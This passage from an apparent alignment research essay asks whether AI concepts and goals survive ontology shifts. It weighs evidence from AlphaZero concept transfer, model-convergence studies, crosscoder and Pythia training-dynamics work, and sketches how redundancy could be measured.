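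This result supports the claim that a general-purpose learner can acquire a concept it doesn't already have, as people did with the honeybees' dance. It also counts against the strongest version of the fear that advanced systems' concepts will be too alien for people to understand. But chess is a narrow domain in which people and AlphaZero see the same board and have the same goal. The sample was also small, and the players may have learned something that only resembled AlphaZero's concept. Checking this would require positions where similar concepts lead to different moves, as in step 6.

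The experiment is also about the reverse of the usual alignment problem, since it transfers a machine's concept to people.

### Which results involve an ontology shift

The comparisons between vision and language models, and the translation between text encoders, show how far similar learners agree when much of their data comes from the same human sources. That agreement makes it more plausible that a successor system would share some of its predecessor's concepts, especially broad categories. But these experiments involve no ontology shift, so they don't test whether a concept survives in a system that has found a better model of the world.

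Fine-tuning changes a single model, but the crosscoder studies don't show that the new version needs variables the old one lacked. The random walks are a borderline case. A word's position on the grid is a new variable in the model's representation, but the model already had the weights that let it infer such positions. It may only be working out a value within an ontology it already had, like the gambler who had allowed for two dice in advance.

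Pretraining provides the clearest case of a real shift. Ge and colleagues found that Pythia first learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. As it does, its prediction error approaches the lowest level possible with those statistics, so reducing the error much further requires variables that depend on more of the text. This is close to what step 2 requires. However, most features that existed before the shift faded, and most of the long-lasting ones formed during or after it. The persistence of these later features shows that concepts can survive a long period of refinement, but not that they survived the replacement of the model that contained them.

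The turnover that Bayazit and colleagues observed later in training is more relevant to goals. The model replaced many word-specific features with grammatical ones while continuing to distinguish singular from plural subjects. This looks like a concept that kept its role as the variables behind it changed. However, the study did not include a control that refitted the old variables, so it did not establish that the later changes were an ontology shift.

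None of these experiments estimates the mediation and redundancy errors in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, or scores a network's features as a condensation. Such a measurement could start from a crosscoder. For a feature such as the language of a document, researchers could test redundancy by checking whether each half of the document determines it on its own. Mediation would be much harder to test, because the two halves share far more than their language.
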